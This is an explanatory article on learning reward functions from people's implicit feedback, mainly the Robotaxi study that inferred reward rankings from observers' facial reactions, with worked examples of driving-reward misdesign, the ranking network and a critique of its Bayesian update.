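# Inferring What People Value from Their Reactions to a Simulated Driving Agent

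## Reward functions and the ways machines learn them

A person watches a simulated taxi drive around a small grid of streets on a screen. The taxi hits a parked car, and the person frowns. A camera records the frown and sends it to a program. The person is not trying to teach the program anything, and the program has no description of the taxi's job. The program has to infer which events the person considers good or bad from that frown and the person's other facial expressions over the next few minutes.

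The problem belongs to reward learning, the branch of machine learning that uses evidence from people to infer what they want a machine to do. People usually provide this evidence deliberately, by demonstrating the task or picking the better of two attempts. A frown, however, is not intended to teach the machine. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the simulated driving agent, called Robotaxi, to record people's faces while they watched it.

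### Agents, rewards and returns

The taxi is an *agent*, a program that acts step by step in its surroundings. The *state* at each step consists of the positions of the taxi, passengers, roadblocks and parked cars on the grid. The taxi then takes an *action*, which is a move on the grid. A *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in every state. For example, the taxi's policy could be to always head for the nearest passenger or to wander at random.

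A *reward function* is a rule that scores how good each event or state is. In Robotaxi, picking up a passenger scores 6 points, hitting a roadblock scores −1, hitting a parked car scores −5, and everything else scores 0. The *return* is the total over a whole run, so a taxi that picks up two passengers and hits one roadblock and one parked car finishes with 6 + 6 − 1 − 5 = 6. Many systems also multiply later rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a passenger ten steps away counts for about 3.6 points instead of 6. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error to maximize its expected return.

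Small changes in the rewards can completely change the best behaviour. Suppose the only way to a passenger leads through a parked car, and nothing else on the grid matters. The trip earns 6 − 5 = 1 point, which is better than standing still, so the best policy is to hit the car. If hitting the car lost 7 points instead of 5, the best policy for an equally skilled taxi would be to leave the passenger waiting.

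The reward function relevant to the program behind the camera describes what the watching person wants. The program has no direct access to this *hidden reward function*.

### Why driving rewards are hard to write

Robotaxi's reward function fits on one line because only three kinds of event carry reward. Real driving involves many more considerations. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, and notes that passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently. The considerations also come in different units. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, an afternoon in court or time in prison, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into another.

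Even a seemingly simple item like progress towards the destination is awkward to score. If the car earns credit for the share of the route it covers, a car that always stops exactly halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and declines to start the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels half the time, as presumably would other passengers.

They also gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from the people who had designed the reward functions. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of an imaginary drive in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and of another in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed the higher return.

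The 2017 reward function that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress. It measured collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave it a weight of 0.00002. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route would therefore earn roughly 500 points for distance and lose a tiny fraction of a point for the damage.

Two of the nine did rank the parked car above the crash, which leaves open how much crashing they would tolerate. Knox and colleagues measured this with a gamble. In their illustration, a crash halfway scores −10, staying parked scores −5 and a completed trip scores +10. A car that completes one trip in four and crashes on the other three averages −5, exactly what it would score by staying parked. Anything better than one success per three crashes therefore makes driving the higher-scoring choice, and with one-kilometre trips that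 works out at a collision every 830 metres. When they ran the sum on the published reward functions, none of the nine required safer driving than their estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety is beside the point.)

Designers keep collision penalties low because an agent that starts out driving badly, and is penalized heavily for each crash, may learn not to move at all. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several driving rewards, describes this outcome for a reward that consists only of a collision penalty, where the best strategy is often to stay stationary. Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but would solve it in training, for example by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving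 improves. That seems right to methodologists and laypeople alike, because how bad a crash is does not depend on how well the car currently drives.

Those reward functions date from 2017 to 2020, and driving systems have changed considerably since then. Many now learn by imitating human drivers before they train on a reward, often a benchmark score that combines collisions, comfort, progress and a few other measurements. Weighing the objectives against each other is still a problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that designers still usually tune the weights by hand, and warn that a system can raise its combined score by exploiting one easy component without driving better overall. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) repeats the complaint about risk tolerance and wrong preference orderings, citing a later large survey. *A Comprehensive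 Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that work on the CARLA simulator still relies on sparse or badly shaped rewards and combines several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them.

### Learning the reward instead

If people cannot write down the reward function, a program can try to learn it from something they find easier to provide. The oldest of the usual sources is demonstrations. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, reverses the usual training problem by starting from recorded behaviour and searching for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good choice. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction by Jordan Alexander, uses the example of driving. An algorithm estimates from recordings of human drivers how much more a pedestrian matters than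 a stop sign, so nobody has to set the weights by hand.

Many reward functions fit the same recording. A function that gives zero reward to everything fits any recording, since under it no behaviour is better than any other. To choose among the functions that fit, Ng and Russell's method favours one that makes the expert's action better than the next-best action by a wide margin, and that keeps rewards small and gives them in few places.

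Demonstrations are also generally assumed to be optimal under the person's own internal reward function, an assumption that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes in its definition. With cars, it is also unclear whether people want to be driven the way they drive. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites some earlier studies that found drivers prefer a style like their own and others that found they prefer a more defensive one.

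Comparisons require less skill from people. Almost anyone can tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, though almost nobody could specify the joint movements that would make it run. A person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program then fits a reward function under which the chosen pieces tend to score higher. (Some driving methods skip the reward function and adjust the policy directly from the choices.) But comparisons take time to collect. For one driving agent, in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled 2,000 pairs of two-second clips as "prefer left", "prefer right" or "cannot tell", which took about ten hours. The results also depend heavily on which pairs people see. Yang and colleagues observe that a comparison may improve the policy very little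 if it exposes no real trade-off, such as one between comfort and safety.

A designer's failed attempt at a reward function can also be evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that she wants to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function has no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises the function literally can drive into it.

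Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the places she had in mind when she wrote it. None of those places contained lava, so a function that penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. Alice's choice of the one that ignores it therefore gives no information about her view of lava. A robot that assigns some probability to both functions, and plans to avoid bad surprises, goes around the lava.

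### Reactions as another source

People also provide evidence unintentionally when they watch a machine. Cui and colleagues mention scowls at robot vacuum cleaners and eyebrows raised at cruise control. A *reaction* here is any facial, bodily, neural or behavioural response to something an agent does. It is *implicit feedback* when it carries information about the agent's performance but the person does not mean it as instruction. *Explicit feedback* covers the demonstrations, ratings, comparisons and corrections that people give in order to teach.

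Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction differently in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They separate what a person intends from how directly the person expresses it. In their scheme, a spoken complaint to a household robot is implicit, even though the speaker means to complain, because a program has to interpret the words before it can use them. A grimace at the same robot is also implicit, but unintentional.

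Reactions are an attractive source of feedback because people have them anyway, so they take no extra time to give. Cui and colleagues expect reactions to provide less information per minute than explicit feedback and to be harder to interpret. A smile, for example, can express satisfaction or encouragement, but also amusement or frustration.

*Affective reactions* are changes in the face, body or brain that accompany the way a person takes an event, such as a wince, a faster pulse or a burst of electrical brain activity. The word "affective" fits the brain signals only loosely. Zhuang and colleagues recorded 20 people in a driving simulator and measured a brain wave that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car in front brakes. This wave grows with surprise and mental effort, so a large one marks a demanding moment, which the driver may or may not have disliked. The error potential, a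 brain response that appears when someone sees a mistake, is closer to disapproval. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used decoded error potentials from twelve people as extra reward during training. Learning sped up for nearly all twelve, including some whose signals the decoder read with only moderate accuracy. Blood flow in the front of the brain is another candidate signal, which *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) links to how well an agent is doing.

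*Behavioural reactions* are things a person does in response to the machine: braking, pressing the accelerator, taking over the wheel. Schwager and colleagues, a group led from Porsche, used pedal presses and speed adjustments by 43 people in a simulator to change how an assisted car chose its speed. One of their examples, from an earlier study on real roads, shows that an action can be as indirect a sign of a wish as a facial expression. As the assisted car slowed for two successive lower speed limits, the driver pressed the accelerator four times. The driver wrote afterwards that they wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly, so a car that copied the four presses would not have met that wish.

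Unlike a frown, a press on the accelerator has a direction. But it also changes what happens next. A driver who brakes in time never sees the collision, so no reaction to it can be recorded, whereas a spectator's frown doesn't change the taxi's course. Behavioural reactions can also easily become teaching. Schwager and colleagues told their participants that the driving functions would adjust to their preferences in some way, so some of the pedal presses may have been attempts to teach the system.

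### The name "inverse reward design"

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues coined the term *inverse reward design* in 2017 for cases where the evidence is a reward function that somebody wrote and the unknown is the one that person had in mind. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) still uses it that way. The term also loosely fits a person frowning at a simulated taxi, because a program infers a reward function from human evidence. But the person frowning has not designed anything, and Cui and colleagues call the problem, more exactly, *learning from implicit human feedback*. In their formulation, the person's reward function is hidden, and the probability of a given reaction depends on both that function and what the agent has done.

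## The Robotaxi experiment and the reactions it recorded

To learn what a frown indicates about a hidden reward function, researchers need frowns from people whose wishes they already know. Cui and colleagues therefore told the people watching the taxi that their pay would depend on how well it did.

### A taxi with three plans

Robotaxi's streets form an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi, which looks like a yellow bus, can go straight, turn left or turn right at each step. At the edge of the map it has to turn, and it turns towards the farther side. The map starts with two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. When the taxi drives onto an object, the object disappears, and two steps later another of the same kind appears on a random free square. One run, or *episode*, lasts 200 steps.

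Cui and colleagues gave the taxi three plans, because a taxi that always drove well would have shown observers many pickups and hardly any crashes. Under the first plan, the taxi uses the real rewards and seeks passengers. Under the second, it seeks roadblocks, as if a roadblock were worth +6, a passenger −1 and a parked car −5. The third swaps the values of roadblocks and parked cars, so the taxi seeks parked cars. The taxi almost always takes the shortest path to whatever has the highest value under its current plan, so it drives into parked cars as efficiently as it collects passengers.

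(The program finds these paths by *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how much reward the taxi can still collect from each position until the estimates settle. It leaves out the disappearing and reappearing of objects, since the full problem has too many states to compute.)

The taxi picks a plan at random at the start and again each time it reaches an object. At each step in between, it also has a 0.1 chance of drawing again. A third of those draws return the plan it was already following, so it switches plans this way about once in 15 steps. Cui and colleagues guessed that the switches would provoke reactions by upsetting people's expectations. For example, the taxi might head for a passenger for several steps, so that the observer starts to expect the money, and then turn towards a parked car.

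### Making people care about the taxi

The instructions placed each participant in Robo Valley, a city where people make money by hiring robots instead of working. Participants received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 per episode to lease a taxi. Three leases used up the $12, so their earnings from Robotaxi depended on the taxi's score, at a dollar a point. The experimenters added or removed chips after each episode, and participants exchanged their chips for an Amazon gift card at the end.

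The taxi was a poor investment. If it reaches passengers (+$6), roadblocks (−$1) and parked cars (−$5) equally often, its earnings average zero and the observer loses the price of the lease. Participants could not have known this in advance, and they had many collisions to react to.

The payments give every moment of the video a label. When the taxi hits a parked car, the person watching has just lost $5, and the recording shows their face around that time. The team released the raw recordings as *Dataset for Paper "The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback"* (2020). Each face image is numbered by time step, and a separate file lists the reward at that step and whether the taxi's action was optimal. Researchers have to apply for access.

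The labels are accurate only to the extent that the incentive makes participants' feelings match the rewards. Someone can want the gift card and still enjoy watching a bus hit a parked car, but the label for that moment is −5 either way. The order of the three rewards is more reliable than their sizes. Hardly anyone would rather lose $5 than $1, but losing $5 may not feel five times as bad.

Two other parts of the design were meant to make the outcome matter more to participants. The poker chips made gains and losses tangible, and participants chose which vehicle to lease, without knowing that the choice changed only its appearance. Cui and colleagues hoped that people would care more about a taxi they had picked themselves, though they describe this, too, as speculation.

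Before watching, each participant drove the taxi in a practice session that did not count towards their pay. Someone still learning the rules may look puzzled for reasons unrelated to the taxi's performance, and will look less puzzled as they learn. Cui and colleagues had no easy way to model that change, so they tried to have participants learn the rules beforehand.

The experimenters told participants that the camera would record their reactions "for research purposes", but did not mention that a program might learn from them. In several earlier studies, researchers had explicitly asked people to teach a machine with their facial expressions. The Robotaxi participants received no such instruction, and each watched in an isolated room. Still, they knew that someone was interested in their reactions, which may have made some more expressive and others more guarded.

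Seventeen people each watched three episodes, for a total of 51 episodes and about 10,000 time steps. Fourteen of them also watched a robot arm sort rubbish. The participants were a narrow group. Most were computer science students, and ten were men. The average age was 20, and the oldest participant was 28. Thirteen had studied AI technically, in classes or otherwise, and only one had no previous exposure to AI or robots.

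### Scoring a guessed ranking

Someone studying one of these recordings can try to rank the three kinds of event by how much each was worth to the observer. There are six possible rankings. Cui and colleagues compare a guessed ranking with the true one using *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of pairs of events in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three kinds of event make three pairs, so tau can take only four values.

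| Guessed ranking, best to worst | Pairs in the right order | Tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| passenger, roadblock, parked car | 3 | 1 |
| passenger, parked car, roadblock | 2 | 1/3 |
| roadblock, passenger, parked car | 2 | 1/3 |
| roadblock, parked car, passenger | 1 | −1/3 |
| parked car, passenger, roadblock | 1 | −1/3 |
| parked car, roadblock, passenger | 0 | −1 |

Random guesses average 0.

Tau doesn't depend on which pair is in the wrong order, but for a taxi, which pair it is can matter a great deal. Both rankings that score 1/3 have one pair in the wrong order. A taxi that swaps the two kinds of collision still looks for passengers and can still make money, while one that ranks roadblocks above passengers keeps driving into roadblocks.

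A judge who always recognizes the good event but orders the two bad ones at random would score 1 half the time and 1/3 the other half, for an average of about 0.67.

### Six people try to read the faces

Before training a program on the recordings, Cui and colleagues ran what they call a *human proxy test*, in which the paper's six authors did the program's task themselves. Each author watched one shortened episode from each of the 17 participants. The screen showed the participant's face next to a map that hid what things were, with the taxi shown as a dark green circle, the objects as patches of colour, and the background in the colour of whatever the taxi had last reached. After each episode, the author ranked the three colours from best to worst.

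The taxi's movements were little help because it followed plans that targeted each colour about equally often. An author had to notice, for example, that the participant kept frowning when the background turned blue.

With 17 participants and three pairs each, every author had 51 pairs to put in order. The number they got right follows from their mean tau, and Cui and colleagues also tested whether each author's 17 scores differed from the zero expected of random guessing:

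| Author's mean tau | Pairs in the right order, out of 51 | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.569 | 40 | .004 |
| 0.294 | 33 | .059 |
| 0.255 | 32 | .123 |
| 0.216 | 31 | .185 |
| 0.098 | 28 | .319 |
| −0.176 | 21 | .179 |

The mean across the six authors was 0.209, which corresponds to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the author had only been guessing. Researchers usually require a p-value below .05, but testing six authors makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance, so Cui and colleagues divided that threshold by six (a *Bonferroni correction*), lowering it to .0083. Only the best author passed. One author did worse than guessing, though not by enough to rule out chance.

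Cui and colleagues conclude that the reactions contain enough information to rank the rewards, and that people differ in their ability to use it. The best author got 40 of 51 pairs right, which is good evidence that the faces carried some information, because a score that high would be very unlikely by chance, even with six people trying.

"Enough to rank the rewards" is too generous. The score of 0.569 is below the 0.67 that a judge would average by telling good from bad and guessing the order of the two bad events, so the test doesn't establish that anyone could tell a roadblock from a parked car by looking at a face. The other five authors couldn't reliably use whatever information the faces held, although they had designed the experiment and knew that one colour was good and two were bad.

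Human judges have also struggled to interpret people's reactions to other machines. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 40 people talking about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, or said too much or too little. After each exchange, the users pressed a button to say whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. Seventeen raters then watched 20 silent clips and tried to pick out the mistakes the users had noticed.

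The raters were right 56% of the time on average. Since only six of the 20 clips contained a mistake, a rater who answered "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, the same as the best rater. The raters also didn't agree with each other. Janssens and colleagues infer that people often notice a robot's mistake without letting it show.

Robotaxi's observers had more reason to show facial reactions than the recipe robot's users, who lost nothing from its mistakes and had a button for registering them. Janssens and colleagues' raters also had to judge each short clip separately, while an author in the human proxy test could watch many events and needed to give only one ranking at the end. Hints too weak to settle any single event can add up over an episode.

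A trained program may also get more information from a face than a person does. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) had 60 people in virtual reality follow a robot guide through a warehouse. The robot sometimes spun on the spot or led them the wrong way, and the participants rated how surprising its behaviour was on a five-point scale. A hundred paid annotators then tried to guess those ratings from eight-second clips and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

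When Zhang and colleagues' annotators saw only an animated copy of the person's face, they were right 20% of the time, the same as random guessing. Seeing a moving map of the robot and its surroundings instead raised this to 30%, and seeing both raised it to 32%. But a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 30% from the facial measurements alone. The annotators evidently missed some information in the face, although the comparison is slightly unfair to them because an animated copy is harder to read than a real face.

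### Frowns, nods and smiles

While ranking colours, the Robotaxi researchers noticed seven gestures that helped them: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Two of the researchers then marked the frames where each gesture began and ended, without seeing what the taxi was doing. They did not train for this or check how well their marks agreed, because they wanted the marks mainly to help train the program. The patterns that follow are therefore rough.

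Cui and colleagues plotted how often each kind of event occurred in the seconds around the start of a gesture. Frowns tended to go with collisions and nods with passengers.

The plots for roadblocks and parked cars, however, had nearly the same shape for most gestures. The plots pool all participants, so individuals may still have reacted differently to losing $1 and losing $5. But a single frown from someone whose reactions the program hasn't seen before is weak evidence of which loss occurred.

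Not knowing whether people react differently to small and large losses is a problem for driving, because the published reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined went wrong mainly in how heavily they weighed a crash against everything else. If people frown in much the same way at both, a program could learn from their frowns that crashing is bad, but not how heavily to weigh it.

Smiles made up a large share of all the gestures and were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as positive feedback. In Robotaxi, such a system would have wrongly counted many smiles as praise. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be specific to their experiment. People might well laugh when a bus hits parked cars, even with their own money at stake. But Cui and colleagues also point to older research in which people smiled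 at things they plainly disliked.

In one of those studies, *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) first asked 15 people to describe a frustrating experience and show the frustration in their faces. In 90% of these acted cases, people did not smile. The researchers then frustrated 27 other people for real with a web form. It rejected their answers over the date format and the length of a text box, stopped them from copying what they had already typed, and displayed a large timer next to an invented claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. It then gave them a series of nearly impossible CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and finally asked them to explain to the camera why they had been so slow.

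This time people smiled in 90% of cases, although they reported being significantly frustrated. The contrast is a good reason not to tell participants to teach with their faces, because a program trained on posed frustration would learn to associate frustration with an expression that frustrated people rarely make.

Hoque and colleagues also showed people recordings of real smiles and asked which came from frustration and which from delight. A video of a laughing baby had prompted the delighted smiles. People did worse than chance on the frustrated smiles, while a classifier that tracked how each smile developed over time told the two kinds apart with 92% accuracy. The Robotaxi plots show only when smiles begin, so they would not show differences in how smiles develop.

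## How a reward ranking is computed from facial reactions

Cui and colleagues trained a program on recordings whose rewards they knew, then used its outputs to rank the events in an episode. They did not write rules for what each expression means, because a smile could accompany a pickup or a crash.

### A decision process with a hidden reward

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, the probability of starting in each state, a reward function and a discount factor.

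Cui and colleagues' version for implicit feedback replaces the ordinary reward function with the person's hidden one, and the agent never receives a reward. Instead, it receives observations of the person, such as video frames, at a rate separate from that of its moves. An *observation model* gives the probability of each observation, given everything the agent has done and the person's hidden reward function. The agent still aims for the highest return under that hidden function.

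This resembles a partially observable decision process, the standard model for a robot that can't see all of its surroundings, but here the hidden part is the reward function. The state includes the positions on the grid and anything about the person or the room that affects reactions, such as what the person expects the taxi to do next. Cui and colleagues assume that these expectations can change during an episode while the reward function stays fixed. Under this assumption, someone who frowns at the first crash and shrugs at the fifth still dislikes crashes as much as before.

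An observation model predicts a person's facial reactions from their values. For example, it would give the probability that someone frowns when the taxi hits a parked car, if the crash loses them $5. Nobody has such a model for a real person, so Cui and colleagues trained a model that predicts rewards from facial reactions, using people whose rewards they had set themselves. Training this model, called the *reaction mapping*, is the first stage of their method. In the second stage, the program uses the mapping to infer what a person wants in a task whose rewards it isn't given.

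### From video to features

The camera recorded 30 frames a second. A program called OpenFace 2.0 analyzed each frame for *action units*, which are movements of particular facial muscles, such as lowering the eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the mouth. It estimated whether each of 18 action units was active and how strong 17 of them were, producing 35 numbers per frame.

It also estimates the position and rotation of the head relative to the camera. These depend on where the person sits, so Cui and colleagues subtracted a running average to keep only the changes. They then used a Fourier transform to break the movement in the latest 50 frames into its component frequencies. A nod is a repeated up-and-down rotation, so it appears as a strong component at the nodding frequency.

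Next, they merged groups of consecutive frames by *max pooling*, which keeps each number's largest value in the group. This preserves the full strength of a wince that lasts a few frames, whereas averaging would dilute it with the neutral frames around it.

*OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer tool, describes OpenFace 2.0's classifiers as outdated. OpenFace 2.0's successor, OpenFace 3.0 (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), uses a single deep network for several facial measurements at once. A better detector might catch faint expressions that the Robotaxi mapping missed. But OpenFace 3.0 no longer estimates how strongly an action unit is active, as Wu and colleagues point out, so switching to it would remove 17 of the 35 facial inputs and require retraining the mapping.

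### The network

For each event, the network receives the merged frame in which the event falls and the 12 that follow. Its prediction therefore comes slightly after the event, when the reaction has had time to appear. The 13 merged frames contain 455 numbers describing the face and 702 describing head motion. One layer compresses the facial numbers to 64, and another compresses the head-motion numbers to 32. The combined 96 numbers pass through four more layers, of 128, 128, 64 and 8 units, followed by three outputs. A final step, the *softmax*, converts these outputs into probabilities for +6, −1 and −5 that add up to 1.

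The network is very small for deep learning, with roughly 90,000 adjustable weights. It had to be small because there were only 51 episodes, from 17 people. Cui and colleagues also switched off a random 63% of the units in its hidden layers at each training step to keep it from memorizing individual recordings. A much larger network that worked directly from the pixels never did better than a program that ignores the face and reports how common each reward is. They suspect that the larger network needed more data and tuning than they could give it.

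The network learns only from events that carry reward. Attempts to predict other quantities, such as how good a move was for the taxi's prospects, failed. The network also treats the three rewards as categories, so its output does not represent that −5 is five times as bad as −1.

Cui and colleagues left the street map and the taxi's move out of the inputs so that the same mapping could work for other tasks. Leaving out the map also prevents the network from learning to ignore the face. In Robotaxi, the object determines the reward exactly, so a network with access to the map could simply learn that parked cars mean −5. It would get every training example right but be useless in a task where it hadn't been told which objects are bad. Without the map, however, the network has no context for an expression, so it can't distinguish a frown at a crash from a frown of concentration if the two look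 alike.

### What the loss penalizes

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. With the settings that worked best, the loss for one event is:

loss = −log P(correct reward) − 2 × log P(correct sign) + gesture error

The first term is the *cross-entropy*. It is 0.51 if the network gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The penalty has no upper limit, as Ferrer (2022) explains in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, so a system that gives a wrong answer a probability close to 1 receives a large penalty.

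The cross-entropy alone treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose the taxi has hit a roadblock, so the correct reward is −1, and the network outputs 0.2 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.5 for −5. The cross-entropy, which is the first term, is −log 0.3, or 1.20. It would still be 1.20 if the probabilities for +6 and −5 were swapped, although mistaking a roadblock for a passenger is a worse error than mistaking it for a parked car. The second term accounts for this difference by merging −1 and −5 into a single category, "bad". If the probability of "bad" is the sum of the probabilities of −1 and −5, it is 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and the combined penalties are 1.65 and 2.59.

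The gesture error comes from an extra task. Besides the reward, the network has to predict which gestures two of the researchers marked in the same stretch of video, and whether a gesture looked positive, negative or neutral. Each of the 13 merged frames has ten marks, and the error is the distance between the 130 predictions and the 130 marks. Cui and colleagues added this task to help the network learn useful facial patterns sooner and to discourage overfitting to a small dataset. The marks are needed only for training, so a new recording needs no annotation.

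### Scoring the six rankings

The trained network gives three probabilities for each event but has no information about what the event was. The second stage adds this information. Suppose the taxi has reached three kinds of object, A, B and C, and the program knows that one is worth +6, one −1 and one −5, but not which is which. There are then six possible rankings. Using *Bayes' rule*, the program multiplies each ranking's earlier probability by a factor for how well the ranking fits the new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

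Cui and colleagues take that factor straight from the network. If a ranking has A as the best object, then an encounter with A should have produced a reaction to +6, so the factor is the probability that the network gave to +6. Take one encounter with each object and these outputs:

| Event | P(+6) | P(−1) | P(−5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

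If all six rankings are equally likely at the start, only the products matter. They add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives its probability:

| Ranking, best to worst | Product | Result | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.480 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.216 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
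| C, B, A | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.048 |

The ranking A, B, C is the most probable, with a probability of 0.48, more than twice that of the next ranking. The two rankings that put A first have a combined probability of about 0.70. The reaction to A alone gave +6 a probability of only 0.6. The increase to 0.70 comes from the reactions to B and C, which make those objects unlikely to rank first.

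For each ranking, the program multiplies together the factors from every encounter in the episode, then reports the most probable ranking. Each output can be weak evidence because evidence accumulates over encounters. If the taxi reached each object a second time and the network gave the same outputs, the probability of the ranking A, B, C would rise from 0.48 to about 0.76.

The method always picks one of these six rankings, even when none of them is right. A person who likes two of the objects, or who doesn't care about any of them, fits none of the rankings. This hardly matters for the paid observers in Robotaxi, because the experimenters set the three values. Elsewhere, a program would need a wider range of possibilities. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026), a Yale dissertation, describes a robot that helps a person assemble pizzas and represents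 their preferences as numerical weights that can take many values. The robot keeps a collection of candidate weights and adjusts each one to fit the person's button presses and actions in the task. Unlike the six rankings, these weights can represent differences in how much a person cares.

### When the network's output is the wrong probability

The network's output is the probability of a reward given a reaction. Bayes' rule requires the reverse, the probability of the reaction given the reward. The two can differ a lot, because a classifier's output depends on how common each category was in its training data, as Ferrer explains. Suppose half of the training events had been pickups, a quarter roadblocks and a quarter parked cars. For a blank face that carries no information, a well-trained network would output 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which are just the proportions of each event in the training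 data.

Cui and colleagues give a short proof that the network's output can nevertheless be used directly in the update. The proof depends on the step P(x | m) = P(x), where x is the reaction and m is the ranking. This step means that the ranking does not affect which reactions the camera is likely to record. They justify it by saying that the person observes the reward.

That justification supports only the narrower claim that once the reward is known, such as a gain of $6, the ranking adds no information about how the person will react. Before the reward is known, the ranking can strongly affect which reactions to expect. For example, if a taxi reaches object A nine times out of ten, the camera will record mostly reactions to gaining $6 if A is a passenger, but mostly reactions to losing $5 if A is a parked car. The step does hold for a taxi that reaches all three objects equally often,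 because the expected mixture of reactions is then the same under every ranking, with a third to each reward.

A strict update divides each of the network's probabilities by the share of that reward in the training data. This follows from applying Bayes' rule to the network itself:

P(reaction | reward) = P(reward | reaction) × P(reaction) / P(reward)

Here, P(reaction) and P(reward) are probabilities in the training data. P(reaction) is the same for every ranking the program scores, so it drops out, but the division by P(reward) remains.

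In the worked example, dividing by the training shares doesn't change the final probabilities. With shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the product for A, B, C becomes (0.6 / 0.5) × (0.4 / 0.25) × (0.5 / 0.25) = 3.84, which is 32 times the original 0.12. The other five products also grow by a factor of 32, because every ranking uses +6, −1 and −5 once each and so is divided by the same three shares. After rescaling, A, B, C still has a probability of 0.48. The shares cancel in the same way whenever the taxi reaches each object an equal number of times.

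The uncorrected update fails when the visits are unequal in number. Suppose the taxi returns to A three more times while the observer watches with a blank face, and the network outputs 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 each time. The uncorrected update multiplies the probabilities of the rankings that put A first by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, and those of all the others by 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, a factor eight times smaller. The probability that A is best rises from 0.70 to 0.95, although the observer has shown no reaction. With the division, each blank look multiplies the probability of every ranking by 1, so the probability that A is best stays at 0.70.

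A successful learner makes unequal visits. A taxi whose current belief is that A is the passenger drives to A repeatedly, and in this example each blank look would strengthen that belief. If crashes had been the most common events in training, the error would be reversed, and blank looks would gradually weaken the belief. The live version of Robotaxi was vulnerable to this problem because the taxi acted on its current belief.

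The seriousness of the problem depends on each reward's share of the training data. If the shares were equal, the division would cancel for any pattern of visits. The shares in the Robotaxi recordings should be nearly equal, because the taxi picked its three plans with equal probability. They may not be exactly equal, because a taxi looking for something else had the least reason to steer around passengers. It lost 1 point for a passenger under both of the other plans, but 5 for a parked car. Even with shares of 36%, 33% and 31%, twenty blank reactions to the same object would favour +6 over −1 by nearly six to one. The actual counts can't be openly checked because the Robotaxi dataset's files are restricted.

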